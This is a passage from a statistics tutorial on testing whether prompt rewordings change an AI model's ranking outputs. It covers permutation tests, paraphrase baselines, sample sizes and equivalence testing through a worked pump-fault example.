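Run-to-run variation can also affect comparisons between models. *AlienBench* (2026), which had models describe creatures from an alien planet, tested whether rewording the prompt changed the order of the models' scores. It collected ten answers per model for each paraphrase. Few pairs of wordings gave similar orders, and the paper acknowledges that sampling noise may be part of the reason.

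### Why subtracting the baseline doesn't correct the distance

Subtracting the rerun baseline (the distance between the two original batches) from the distance between the original and edited batches usually underestimates the edit's effect when there is one. If the edit has no effect, the difference is zero on average, because both distances contain the same amount of noise.

Suppose the pump shares are the true probabilities, so the true TV is 0.20. With twenty runs per batch, the normal approximation gives an average plug-in TV of 0.28 between the two reports and an average rerun baseline of 0.16. Subtracting the baseline leaves about 0.11 (before rounding), little more than half the true distance. With 200 runs, the averages are 0.22 and 0.05, and subtracting leaves 0.16. Subtraction removes too much because noise adds less to the TV when there is a real difference, since chance errors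 can then shrink the difference as well as enlarge it.

A single baseline measurement is also noisy. Two batches of twenty original runs could easily be 0.10 or 0.25 apart, and the engineer's conclusion would depend on which occurred.

No other formula can remove the bias completely. For a fixed number of runs, the average value of any estimate is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities, while TV contains absolute values, which have a sharp corner at 0 that no polynomial can match. Squared differences don't have this problem. An unbiased estimate of the sum of squared differences between the two distributions is

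(agreement within the original) + (agreement within the reworded) − 2 × (agreement between them).

For the pump, the unbiased estimate is 0.411 + 0.263 − 2 × 0.340 = −0.006. A true squared distance can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below 0 to average 0 when nothing has changed. Squaring the observed differences would give 0.06. With 200 runs per batch and the same proportions, the unbiased estimate is 0.054, close to the 0.06 those shares imply.

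This estimate is a version of the MMD described earlier, with a kernel that counts only identical rankings as similar. Its errors cancel out when it is averaged over many cases, which makes it useful for that purpose. It is less useful for describing a single edit, because a squared distance is hard for users to interpret and taking its square root brings the bias back.

### The permutation test

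A *permutation test* does not require correcting the distance. It uses the runs already collected to find how often chance would produce a distance at least as large as the observed one. Rauba and colleagues use this approach in a method they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. Their *null hypothesis*, the assumption they try to reject, is that the original and edited prompts have exactly the same output distribution.

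If that is true, the label "original" or "reworded" on a run carries no information about its ranking, and moving the labels around makes no difference to the probabilities. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. For the pump, the test goes as follows:

1. Compute the TV between the two batches, which is 0.20.
2. Put all forty rankings into one pool.
3. Shuffle the pool and deal it into two new batches of twenty.
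4. Compute the TV between the new batches.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 9,999.
6. Count the shuffles with a TV of at least 0.20.

The *p-value* is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles at or above the observed distance) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The added ones count the real arrangement as one of the possible shuffles, so p can never be 0. (Very small batches also limit how low it can go.)

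The pump has few enough rankings to work out the result of every possible shuffle exactly:

| TV between shuffled batches | Share of shuffles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 32% |
| 0.20 | 39% |
| 0.30 | 19% |
| 0.40 or more | 5% |

The p-value is 0.63, because 63% of shuffles produce a TV of 0.20 or more. The software should compare whole-number counts when it looks for ties. If rounding made it miss the shuffles that give exactly 0.20, the p-value would fall to 0.24.

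The p-value also depends on the choice of statistic. The chi-square statistic of 3.2 has a p-value of about 0.36, lower than the 0.63 for TV, because more than half of the chi-square statistic comes from the two BCA answers. Neither p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but in another case one might be, so the engineer should choose the statistic in advance.

Shuffling takes much less compute than running the original prompt thousands more times to see how far apart its batches usually are. The two methods should give similar results. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which tests whether a provider is serving the model it claims to serve, simulated the distribution of its statistic 1,000 times and checked that shuffling produced the same trends.

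### What the test assumes and what the baseline is for

The test can also reject the null hypothesis because the provider updated the model between batches. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a permutation test to detect such changes. It sends the same prompt to a service at different times and compares the probabilities of the first token. A low p-value indicates that the service has changed.

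The engineer can run the same check on the two original batches. A low p-value there would suggest that something other than the wording changed during the experiment. This makes the second original batch worth running, even though the permutation test on the edit doesn't strictly need it. If the engineer interleaved the batches in random order, they can also shuffle labels only within each round, so that the test allows for any such change.

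Shuffling individual runs also tests only the particular edit being studied. Suppose the engineer writes ten synonym edits and runs each twenty times. Those 200 runs aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence about synonyms in general, because all twenty runs of one edit share the effect of its wording. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, address a similar problem in market research, where models playing different personas give feedback on messages. They show that two common tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, are invalid once the analysis includes realistic variation in prompt phrasing, and they propose a permutation test that allows for it.

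### Rauba's version for free text

Rauba and colleagues designed their method for free text, where two answers are rarely identical. They convert each answer into an embedding and measure the cosine similarity between pairs. One set of similarities comes from pairs of answers to the original input, and the other from pairs with one answer to the original input and one to the edited input. They compare the two sets with Jensen-Shannon divergence, then shuffle the answers and repeat the calculation.

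*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) originally described shuffling the similarities between answers instead of the answers themselves. The later version corrects this because the similarities are correlated. Twenty answers per prompt would produce 190 similarities within the original batch and 400 between batches, but one unusual answer affects many of them. Treating them as independent observations can make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

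The comparison can miss a change in how often each ranking appears. Suppose the original prompt gives ABC half the time and ACB half the time, while the edited prompt always gives ABC. Two original answers match half the time, and so do an original and an edited answer. The two sets of similarities therefore look the same, although the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of rankings is 0.50. Computing TV directly on the rankings avoids this problem and needs no embeddings.

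In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles (a comedian, a robot from the future, a conference reviewer and a child) to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles was significant, and five of the eight with other roles were. For the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests were significant with medical roles and 6 of 28 with other roles. The researchers conclude that the smaller models are less robust.

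The size of a distance did not reliably indicate whether it was significant. The "nurse" role gave a significant distance of 0.24 for Gemma-2-9B, while the "child" role gave a larger distance of 0.27 for GPT-4 that was not significant. Each distance therefore has to be compared with the distances that chance produces for the same model.

However, the finding that medical roles leave the answers unchanged depends on the embedding model. With three alternative embedding models, all four medical roles had significant effects, though these were still mostly smaller than the effects of the comedian or the child.

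Their second case study used prompts about heart disease risk. Some edits changed details that shouldn't affect the recommendation, such as the patient's name, and others changed cholesterol or diabetes status enough to require different advice. A good model should show few statistically significant changes for the first kind of edit and many for the second. Phi-3 was the best choice for a user who would accept a 1% false alarm rate, and Mistral-7B was the best at 5%.

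In the third, they kept the prompt fixed and changed the model. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 gave answers that differed significantly from GPT-4's. This doesn't show that the other models answer like GPT-4, because the test may have missed real differences.

### What a high p-value means

The pump's p-value of 0.63 means that if the rewording had no effect, a distance of 0.20 or more would occur about 63% of the time. It isn't the probability that the rewording had no effect. Rauba and colleagues describe a failure to reject in their own test as finding no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure, which doesn't show that the distributions are identical.

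The pump data are also compatible with a real effect. If the true TV were 0.20, two batches of twenty would be 0.28 apart on average, so the observed distance is below average for an effect of that size. The engineer therefore can't claim either that the rewording changed the rankings or that it left them unchanged.

### Testing many edits

An evaluator who tests many edits is likely to find at least one significant result by chance. If none of the edits affects an assistant's rankings and the evaluator tests twenty of them independently at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

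The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the twenty edits would need a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. Testing twenty edits instead of one requires about 1.9 times as many runs per edit to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect, under Rauba and colleagues' formula for the number of runs.

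*Holm's method* gives the same protection and rejects at least as often. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The number of tests should include every edit and every distance measure the evaluator tried, because neither correction works if the evaluator leaves out the tests that found no significant effect.

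Ranking the edits by raw distance is also unreliable, because the largest of twenty noisy distances tends to be an overestimate. Comparing raw distances between models can mislead too, if one model varies more than another from run to run. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave three models puzzles with several correct solutions, a hundred times each. On Sudoku, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always chose the same solution, while Claude Opus 4.8 spread its answers much more widely. With a hundred runs per batch, a model that chose evenly among five solutions would show a TV distance of about 0.11 between two batches by chance alone, while one that always chose the same solution would show 0.

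### When an edit is meant to change one thing

Reruns are the right control for measuring an edit's effect, but they aren't enough to establish its cause. Suppose an engineer changes "he heard a noise" to "she heard a noise" in the pump report, and the assistant starts ranking the motor fault lower. A permutation test could show that the edit changed the ranking distribution, but the assistant might react to any one-word change in that sentence. To attribute the effect to gender, the engineer has to compare it with the effect of other small edits.

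Yang and colleagues make this argument about *counterfactual prompting*, in which researchers change one feature of an input, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the output to that feature. They used 919 clinical vignettes from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in which gender was not relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

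The result was different for a 70-billion-parameter model, which changed its answer significantly more often after gender swaps than after paraphrases (7.4% vs. 6.0%, p = 0.04). The larger model was less sensitive overall, but there was some evidence that it reacted specifically to gender.

The paraphrases have to match the targeted edit in size. When Yang and colleagues had paraphrases change 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. They therefore had GPT-5.2 write a separate paraphrase for each edit, with up to 50 attempts to match the share of tokens the edit changed. For a gender swap that changed one token out of 58, the matching paraphrase turned "somewhat intense" into "fairly intense".

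They then reanalysed *MedPerturb*, a dataset of 100 clinical vignettes. *MedPerturb* had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language or added colourful language. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each vignette, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Applying five measures of change to each combination of edit, model and question gave 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12, all of them for colourful language and the smaller model.

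Matching worked less well for the style edits. Of the edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% were matched with a paraphrase of nearly the same size, and the rest were matched with a smaller one. This should make the style edits look more influential by comparison, so it doesn't explain why so few tests were significant. It may have contributed slightly to the five significant results.

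The choice of control can change whether an edit appears to have an effect. In a further test, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and compared each edit with reruns, shuffling the answers within each vignette. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 differed significantly from reruns, but only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The comparison isn't exact, because the rerun test used sampled answers while the paraphrase tests used the model's probabilities or a majority vote, and the paraphrase tests were more demanding.

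Each model also needs its own baseline because run-to-run variation differs between models. On one question, swapping gender produced divergences of 0.019 and 0.020 in the two models' answers. In the rerun test, the effect was significant only for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose reruns varied less than half as much as the other model's.

### Whether the paraphrase control is too strict

A control that hides most effects might be unable to detect any. Yang and colleagues checked this by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?". The two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after paraphrases.

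A more informative check used *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the *log-odds* of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5, an effect clearly distinguishable from the paraphrase baseline. But the models usually favored one answer so strongly that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed it. Across 4,472 biographies, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

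This is why Yang and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities for each input instead of counting changed answers. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in flip rates was no longer significant for the 8-billion-parameter model (p = 0.09), but the difference in Jensen-Shannon divergence still was (p = 0.00002). They call divergences "per-sample" measures and flip rates "aggregate" ones, but acknowledge that these names are slightly misleading because the divergences are also averaged over inputs.

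Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. An evaluator can still estimate ranking distributions from repeated runs and compare distances case by case, but those distances will have the upward bias described above. The evaluator should therefore run the targeted edit and its paraphrase the same number of times.

An evaluator using the paraphrase control can also miss a real bias by measuring only the size of each change. Suppose changing the operator's gender always makes the assistant rank the motor fault lower, while paraphrases move it just as far but in either direction. The average size of the change would be the same for both, but over many reports the paraphrases' effects would largely cancel out, while changing the gender would lower the fault's average rank.

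This makes one of the paper's other results hard to interpret. *DiscrimEval* is a set of 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a request, with the person's age, race and gender filled in. For Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference from paraphrases for this or the 13 other changes, but their measures ignored the direction of the effect. They did test direction in Bias in Bios, where that test gave the clearest evidence.

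If some paraphrases change the facts, the baseline includes justified changes in the answer, and the threshold for a targeted edit's effect is too high.

### Why invariance tests use reruns

A test of ranking invariance checks whether a meaning-preserving edit changes the distribution of rankings at all, or by more than a set margin. Other paraphrases can't serve as the baseline, because their effect is what the test is meant to measure. With that baseline, a model whose rankings changed greatly under every paraphrase would pass, since no single paraphrase would stand out.

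Reruns have the opposite problem when there are very many of them, because even a tiny effect becomes significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked again about "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 runs of each version, the share of "yes" answers was 87.0% for one and 94.8% for the other, and the p-value was close to 0. (The paper's description of this result also changes "great" to "a great man", which may not mean quite the same thing.)

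Acharyya and colleagues consider such a result statistically significant but of no practical importance to the user. They propose testing a new prompt against a set of acceptable paraphrases. For yes-or-no answers, they compare the new prompt's share of "yes" answers with each paraphrase's share. Their test statistic is the smallest of these differences, and the test rejects the null hypothesis only if it is large.

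Comparing an edit with the spread across paraphrases suits a targeted change, but it would hide the instability that an invariance test is meant to find. If different paraphrases of the pump report put A first anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time, a new wording that put A first 60% of the time would probably pass. A margin chosen in advance handles trivial effects better. With a margin of 0.10, the Fisher edit's TV of 0.078 would be acceptable however small its p-value, while a pump edit with a true TV of 0.20 would fail.

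## How many runs, edits and cases a conclusion needs

Twenty runs of each pump report were too few to tell whether the rewording changed the rankings. A claim about this rewording needs more runs, and a claim about rewording in general also needs more edits and cases.

### What no observed change proves

An engineer who tries a rewording a few times and never sees a change has learned less than it seems. Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of showing a change. The probability of seeing no change in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer can rule out any p that would make this happen less than 5% of the time, and the largest p that remains solves

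(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the change rate:

| Trials with no change | Upper bound on the change rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound is close to 3/n when n, the number of trials, is more than about twenty. A single change in twenty trials would raise the bound from 14% to 22%.

For the pump, a trial could compare the ranking from one run of the original report with the ranking from one run of the reworded report. A mismatch would count as a change. The mismatch rate between independent runs is at least the TV, so twenty matching pairs would also put an upper limit of 0.14 on the TV.

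The 14% limit applies only to this rewording of this report. If each trial used a new report and a new rewording, both drawn at random from what operators write, the limit would apply to the average mismatch rate across such reports and rewordings.

The same bound applies to a ranking that never appeared. BCA didn't occur in the twenty original pump runs, but its true probability there could be as high as 14%, which is more than its 10% share in the reworded runs.

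### The smallest p-value a small test can reach

A permutation test can't give a low p-value if there are only a few ways to shuffle the runs. Six runs can form two batches of three in 20 ways. Swapping the two batches doesn't change the TV between them, so at least two of the 20 arrangements are as extreme as the observed one, and p can't go below 2/20 = 0.10.

| Runs per batch | Arrangements | Smallest possible p |
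|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three runs per batch, even a switch from always ranking ABC to always ranking CBA isn't significant at the 5% level. An engineer who tests twenty edits with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 needs at least six runs per batch.

These minimums apply only when few other ways of dividing the runs separate the rankings completely. Suppose four original runs give ABC twice and ACB twice, and four reworded runs give BAC twice and BCA twice. This split has a TV of 1, but so do five of the other 69 ways to divide the eight runs into two groups of four, so p is 6/70, or about 0.086.

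Shuffling only within rounds, to allow for changes in the service, raises the minimum p-value further. If each of n rounds has one original and one reworded run, there are only 2ⁿ arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.06 with five rounds and 0.03 with six.

A test that can reach significance may still be unlikely to. Suppose the pump shares are the true probabilities. The chi-square statistic then exceeds its chance average by about 0.16 for every run per batch. An 80% chance of a significant result requires an excess of about 10.9, or roughly 70 runs per batch. With twenty, the chance is only about 30%. (These are approximations, because BCA is too rare for the usual chi-square theory to be accurate.)

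### More possible rankings need more runs

The upward bias of the plug-in TV sets a minimum on the number of runs. With K equally likely rankings and many runs n per batch, the average TV from chance alone is about

√(K/(πn)).

Bringing this down to 0.05 takes K/(π × 0.05²) runs per batch, or about 760 for three items and 15,300 for five. (The slightly more accurate formula given earlier, with K − 1 in place of K, lowers the figure for three items to about 640.)

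A model that returns the same few rankings most of the time needs far fewer runs. With the original pump probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, about 210 runs per batch are enough. The engineer can't know in advance how often the model will return each ranking, so a short pilot is useful.

With ten items, every run may give a different ranking. If all 3,628,800 rankings are equally likely, two batches of a thousand runs each have only about a 24% chance of sharing any ranking. When they share none, the plug-in TV is 1, its maximum. If every run's ranking is unique, every shuffle also gives a TV of 1, so the permutation test's p-value is 1 and the engineer has no evidence that the edit did anything. Grouping the rankings avoids this by reducing K.

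### Why testing is cheaper than estimating

It takes fewer runs to detect that two distributions differ than to estimate how far apart they are. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out the cost of detection. Their test tells identical distributions from ones with an L₁ distance (twice the TV) of at least ε, and it is right at least two thirds of the time. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the larger of

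K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and K^(1/2)/ε².

They also prove that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Learning each distribution to the same accuracy would take a number of runs proportional to K/ε².

Their statistic is simple. With x and y for a ranking's counts in the two batches, it adds up

((x − y)² − x − y) / (x + y)

over every ranking that occurred. This equals the chi-square statistic minus the number of different rankings seen, so for the pump it is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8. A large positive value indicates a difference, and −0.8 gives no sign of one.

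The test needs relatively few runs because it doesn't require estimating the probability of any particular ranking. If the prompts produce the same distribution of rankings, the terms average out to about zero. If they don't, small excesses add up over thousands of rankings, even when no single ranking shows a clear difference. Estimating total variation distance (TV) also requires judging the size of those differences, and a real difference can't be distinguished from chance for a ranking seen only once or twice.

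*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) presents a theorem, which it credits to Valiant, about testing whether two distributions are the same. Any method fails on some pairs of distributions if the number of runs grows more slowly than K^(2/3), where K is the number of possible outcomes. Those pairs have a total variation distance (TV) of 0.5. Their frequent outcomes have the same probabilities in both distributions, so the distributions differ only in outcomes that rarely appear.

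*Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* finds that, with K possible rankings and n runs, the plug-in estimate's worst-case error is proportional to √(K/n), while the best possible method's is proportional to √(K/(n ln n)). With a thousand runs, the better method performs roughly as well as the plug-in estimate does with seven thousand. When a ranking's two frequencies are clearly different, the better method uses their plain difference. When they are close, it replaces the absolute value with a polynomial approximation that can be estimated without bias.

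The difference between the number of runs needed for testing and for estimating matters only for long lists. This table shows how the number of required runs grows when the distance to detect or the desired accuracy is fixed. It omits constant factors, so its entries aren't recommended sample sizes.

| Items | Possible rankings | Testing, K^(2/3) | Best estimate, K/ln K | Plug-in estimate, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
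| 5 | 120 | 24 | 25 | 120 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 290 | 590 | 5,040 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 24,000 | 240,000 | 3,600,000 |

An engineer with three causes probably gains little from the more complicated estimator. For an engineer with ten items, none of the options in these columns is practical, so they need either grouped rankings or more information from each request.

### When token probabilities can replace repeated runs

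Some services return the probabilities of the possible next tokens along with the answer. If the pump assistant answers with three letters and nothing else, the engineer can multiply the probability of A, the probability of B after A, and the probability of C after AB to get the probability of the ranking ABC. Doing this for all six rankings under both prompts gives the TV without repeated runs, though small rounding differences between requests can affect the result slightly.

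For longer lists, the engineer can sample answers and look up only those. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, use the identity

TV(P, Q) = average of max(0, 1 − Q(r)/P(r)) over answers r drawn from P.

They compare two models or two servers, but the identity also holds for one model given two prompts. In the pump example, a run that gives ABC contributes 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3. Runs that give ACB or BAC contribute 0, because the reworded report makes those rankings at least as likely as the original does. ABC occurs 60% of the time, so the average is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20.

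This estimate has no upward bias, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of possible rankings. By the bound Price and colleagues use, 738 sampled answers are enough to bring it within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, even when the model ranks ten items.

They count queries, each of which covers one next token. With full probabilities, the number of queries grows as L/ε², where L is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is now the permitted error in TV, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. If the service only lets users choose the start of an answer and sample the next token, their method needs about L²k/ε² queries, where k is the largest number of possible next tokens. For a ten-item ranking written as ten letters, L and k are both 10, so the number of queries grows as 1,000/ε², again leaving out constants and logarithms. This is far fewer than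 if the number of queries grew with the number of possible rankings, which is about 3.6 million.

Token probabilities are much less useful if the assistant explains itself before ranking, because the probability of ABC is then a sum over every explanation that could lead to it. The TV between whole texts is at least as large as the TV between rankings and can be much larger. Price and colleagues ran the same small Qwen model on the same prompt in two programs, vLLM and SGLang, and found a TV of 0.586 over answers of 500 tokens. The engineer couldn't tell from a difference that size between texts whether the rankings had changed.

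A compromise is to sample many explanations, read off the probabilities of the rankings that could follow each one, and average those probabilities. This still takes repeated runs, but each run provides the probabilities of different rankings instead of a single ranking.

The probabilities also have to be the ones the model uses to generate answers. Price and colleagues found that SGLang's standard scoring function gave zero probability to 37% of the answers SGLang had just produced, compared with 0.6% for vLLM. Using these functions moved the estimated TV from 0.586 to 0.550. The server's batch size had a larger effect. Rescoring the same answers in batches of 256 or 1,024 instead of 512 gave estimates of 0.363 and 0.423.

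Random noise in the scores also inflates the estimated distance. Averaging repeated scores of the same answer reduces this effect. The noise builds up with length, so it is probably negligible for a three-letter answer. A more common obstacle is that a service returns scores for only the few most likely tokens, or no scores at all.

### Cases, edits and runs

Most evaluators want a conclusion about the reports that operators will send, so they need to test more than one report and one rewording. Suppose the engineer collects reports of several pump failures with the same three possible causes. For each run of an edited report, the engineer records the bearing's position in the ranking, from 0 (first) to 1 (last), and subtracts its average position in runs of the unedited report to get a change score. The average change score varies for three reasons: some cases are more sensitive than others,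 edits of the same case have different effects, and runs of the same edit differ.

With C cases, E edits per case and R runs per edit, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_case²/C + σ_edit²/(C × E) + σ_run²/(C × E × R)),

where each σ is the standard deviation from that source. This assumes enough runs of the unedited reports for their averages to add little noise. Take standard deviations of 0.15 between cases, 0.10 between edits and 0.20 between runs. (The last is what the original pump counts give on this scale, and the other two are invented.)

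| Cases | Edits per case | Runs per edit | Edited runs in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 300 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.051 |
| 40 | 3 | 10 | 1,200 | 0.026 |

Using four times as many cases halves the error, but doing ten times as many runs barely reduces it, because most of the error comes from variation between cases.

Treating the 300 runs in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 0.27/√300 = 0.016, less than a third of the correct value. Many results that looked significant would then be due to the choice of cases.

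New cases usually cost more than new runs, since someone has to write and check them. If a case costs c_case, an edit c_edit and a run c_run, the most efficient design has

E = (σ_edit/σ_case) × √(c_case/c_edit) and R = (σ_run/σ_edit) × √(c_edit/c_run).

Suppose a case takes an hour to prepare, an edit takes 15 minutes to write and audit, and a run costs as much as six seconds of that labor. The formulas give 1.3 edits per case and 24 runs per edit. Two edits per case would be sensible, because with one the engineer can't separate variation between edits from variation between cases.

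A pilot can supply the standard deviations, but run noise inflates the spread of the edits' averages and has to be subtracted. If runs of the same edit have a standard deviation of 0.20 and each average comes from ten runs, run noise adds 0.20²/10 = 0.004 to the variance of the averages. If that variance is 0.014 within a case, the remaining 0.010 gives a standard deviation of 0.10 between edits.

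The score has to be unbiased, because averaging over cases reduces noise but not bias. The change in position and the unbiased squared distance described in the previous section both meet this requirement, but plug-in TV doesn't. Opposite changes in position cancel when averaged, so the average shows whether rewording moves the bearing in a consistent direction. The squared distance is better for detecting changes in any direction.

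### Bootstrap intervals that keep cases together

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. In a *clustered* bootstrap with ten cases, the engineer draws ten whole cases at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the edits and runs of each one. The engineer then computes the average change score, repeats the process about 10,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the averages as the uncertainty range. Drawing individual runs instead would wrongly treat them as independent.

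A 95% percentile bootstrap interval that resamples cases is too narrow when there are few cases. With ten cases and roughly normal scores, it is about 18% shorter than the standard t-interval, so the t-interval, calculated from the ten case averages, is the better choice. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty from something all the cases share. For example, if one model wrote every edit, the result may not hold for edits written by another model.

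Bootstrapping the plug-in total variation (TV) distance is a bad idea, because sampling noise already inflates the distance and resampling inflates it further. For the pump, the observed TV is 0.20, but the TV between resampled batches averages about 0.28.

### Showing that a change is smaller than a margin

An engineer can support a claim of invariance with *equivalence testing*, since a high p-value from a standard test for a difference is not enough. The engineer reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the change is at least as large as the margin, then looks for evidence against this.

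If a score can move either way, showing that its change is smaller than the margin takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out a fall that large. At the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Suppose the average change score is 0.02 and the margin is 0.10. With ten cases and a standard error of 0.052, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12, so the test for a rise fails. With forty cases, it runs from −0.02 to 0.06, so both tests succeed.

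The same test works for the item ranked first in a single case. Cause A came first in 16 of the 20 original pump runs and 14 of the 20 reworded ones, a change of −0.10 with a 90% interval from −0.32 to 0.12. If A's true probability of coming first were 0.80 under both reports, the engineer would need about 270 runs per batch for an 80% chance of showing that the change is smaller than 0.10 in either direction. If that probability fell to 0.75 under the reworded report, which is still within the margin, the engineer would need about 860 runs per batch.

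For full rankings, the engineer needs an upper limit on the TV. A safe one follows from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far chance can move a quantity when no single run affects it much. Changing one run changes the plug-in TV by at most 1/n. The plug-in estimate is also too high on average, so it won't make the limit too low. With 95% confidence,

true TV ≤ plug-in TV + √(3/n).

The pump's limit is 0.20 + 0.39 = 0.59. With 1,200 runs per batch the added term falls to 0.05, so an observed TV below 0.05 would establish a margin of 0.10. The limit holds for any number of items, but it is conservative, and it is uninformative when the observed TV is close to 1.

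Allowing a margin makes the problem harder when there are many possible rankings. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, study how many runs it takes to tell distributions within an L₁ distance of ε₁ from those at least ε₂ apart, with no guarantee in between. They note that statisticians have long criticised tests of exact equality, since real distributions are rarely identical. Tolerating small differences adds a term that grows almost in proportion to K:

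K × max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂².

The formula is exact only up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Because ε₂ is squared, the required sample size depends on the sizes of the two distances as well as their ratio. Telling a TV below 0.05 from one above 0.20 gives ρ = 0.1/0.4² = 0.625. Halving both distances doubles ρ to 1.25 and makes the added term 2.5 times as large.

### Why a good average doesn't rule out a bad edit

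Suppose an engineer tests twenty edits. Nineteen have a true TV of 0.01 and one has a true TV of 0.80. The average is about 0.05, which is within a margin of 0.10, even though one edit changes the rankings greatly. The engineer would not discover this by narrowing the confidence interval around the average.

An average limits how common bad edits can be, but not how bad the worst one is. If the average TV is 0.05, at most 10% of edits can have a TV of 0.50 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.05.

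If twenty randomly chosen edits all keep the rankings within the allowed margin, up to 14% of the edits they were drawn from could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 edits that all stay within the margin, and even then a rare wording could reverse every ranking. These calculations assume enough runs to classify each edit correctly.

An evaluator worried about the worst case should search for it, for example by having a model write many edits and keeping those with the largest distances. This search tends to pick edits whose distances were overestimated by chance, so the evaluator should rerun each chosen edit and its original and report only the new distance. If the new distance is also large, a harmful edit exists, but a failed search is only weak evidence that there are none, because a better search might find one.

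### Planning a study

An evaluator can settle the numbers in this order:

1. Write down the claim. "This rewording leaves this pump ranking unchanged" needs many runs of two prompts, and "rewording rarely matters for our maintenance reports" needs many reports.
2. Choose what to compare, such as the first item, and the margin. Both should follow from how people will use the ranking.
3. Run a pilot with perhaps five cases, two edits of each and twenty runs per prompt. Use it to count how many different rankings occur, find formatting failures and estimate the three standard deviations. Five cases give only a rough idea of the variation between cases, so it is safer to plan for a somewhat larger value.
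4. Check whether the service returns usable token probabilities. If it does and the answers are short, use them in place of most of the runs.
5. Work out the runs per prompt. A permutation test on a single edit needs at least four per batch to reach 5%, but the number needed to detect a real change, or to show that it is within the margin, is usually much higher.
6. Divide the budget among cases, edits and runs. For the change in the bearing's position, forty cases with three edits and ten runs per edit take 1,200 edited runs. Two batches of ten original runs per case add another 800.
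7. Simulate the whole study. Generate artificial rankings with no change, with a change just inside the margin and with one just outside it, then apply the planned analysis to each. If the simulated studies rarely reach the right conclusion, collect more data or make a narrower claim.
8. Fix the sample sizes and collect new data. Adding runs until a p-value falls below 0.05 produces false alarms far more than 5% of the time. If the budget runs out before the interval is narrow enough, report the result as inconclusive, along with the largest change that the data still allow.

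## What published measurements have found

Published studies give very different answers about how much rewording matters. Jack and colleagues found that it cut the overlap between two lists of recommended brands roughly in half. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that it barely changed a ranking of 15 countries. Lacalamita (2026), in *PARSE*, found that grammar changes made little difference to film recommendations, while heavy typing errors could make a large one. The three studies, all from 2026, differ in nearly every part of their design:

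| | Brands | Countries | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study compares | The set of brands recommended in each answer | The order of 15 countries, built from choices between two | Features of a list of ten films |
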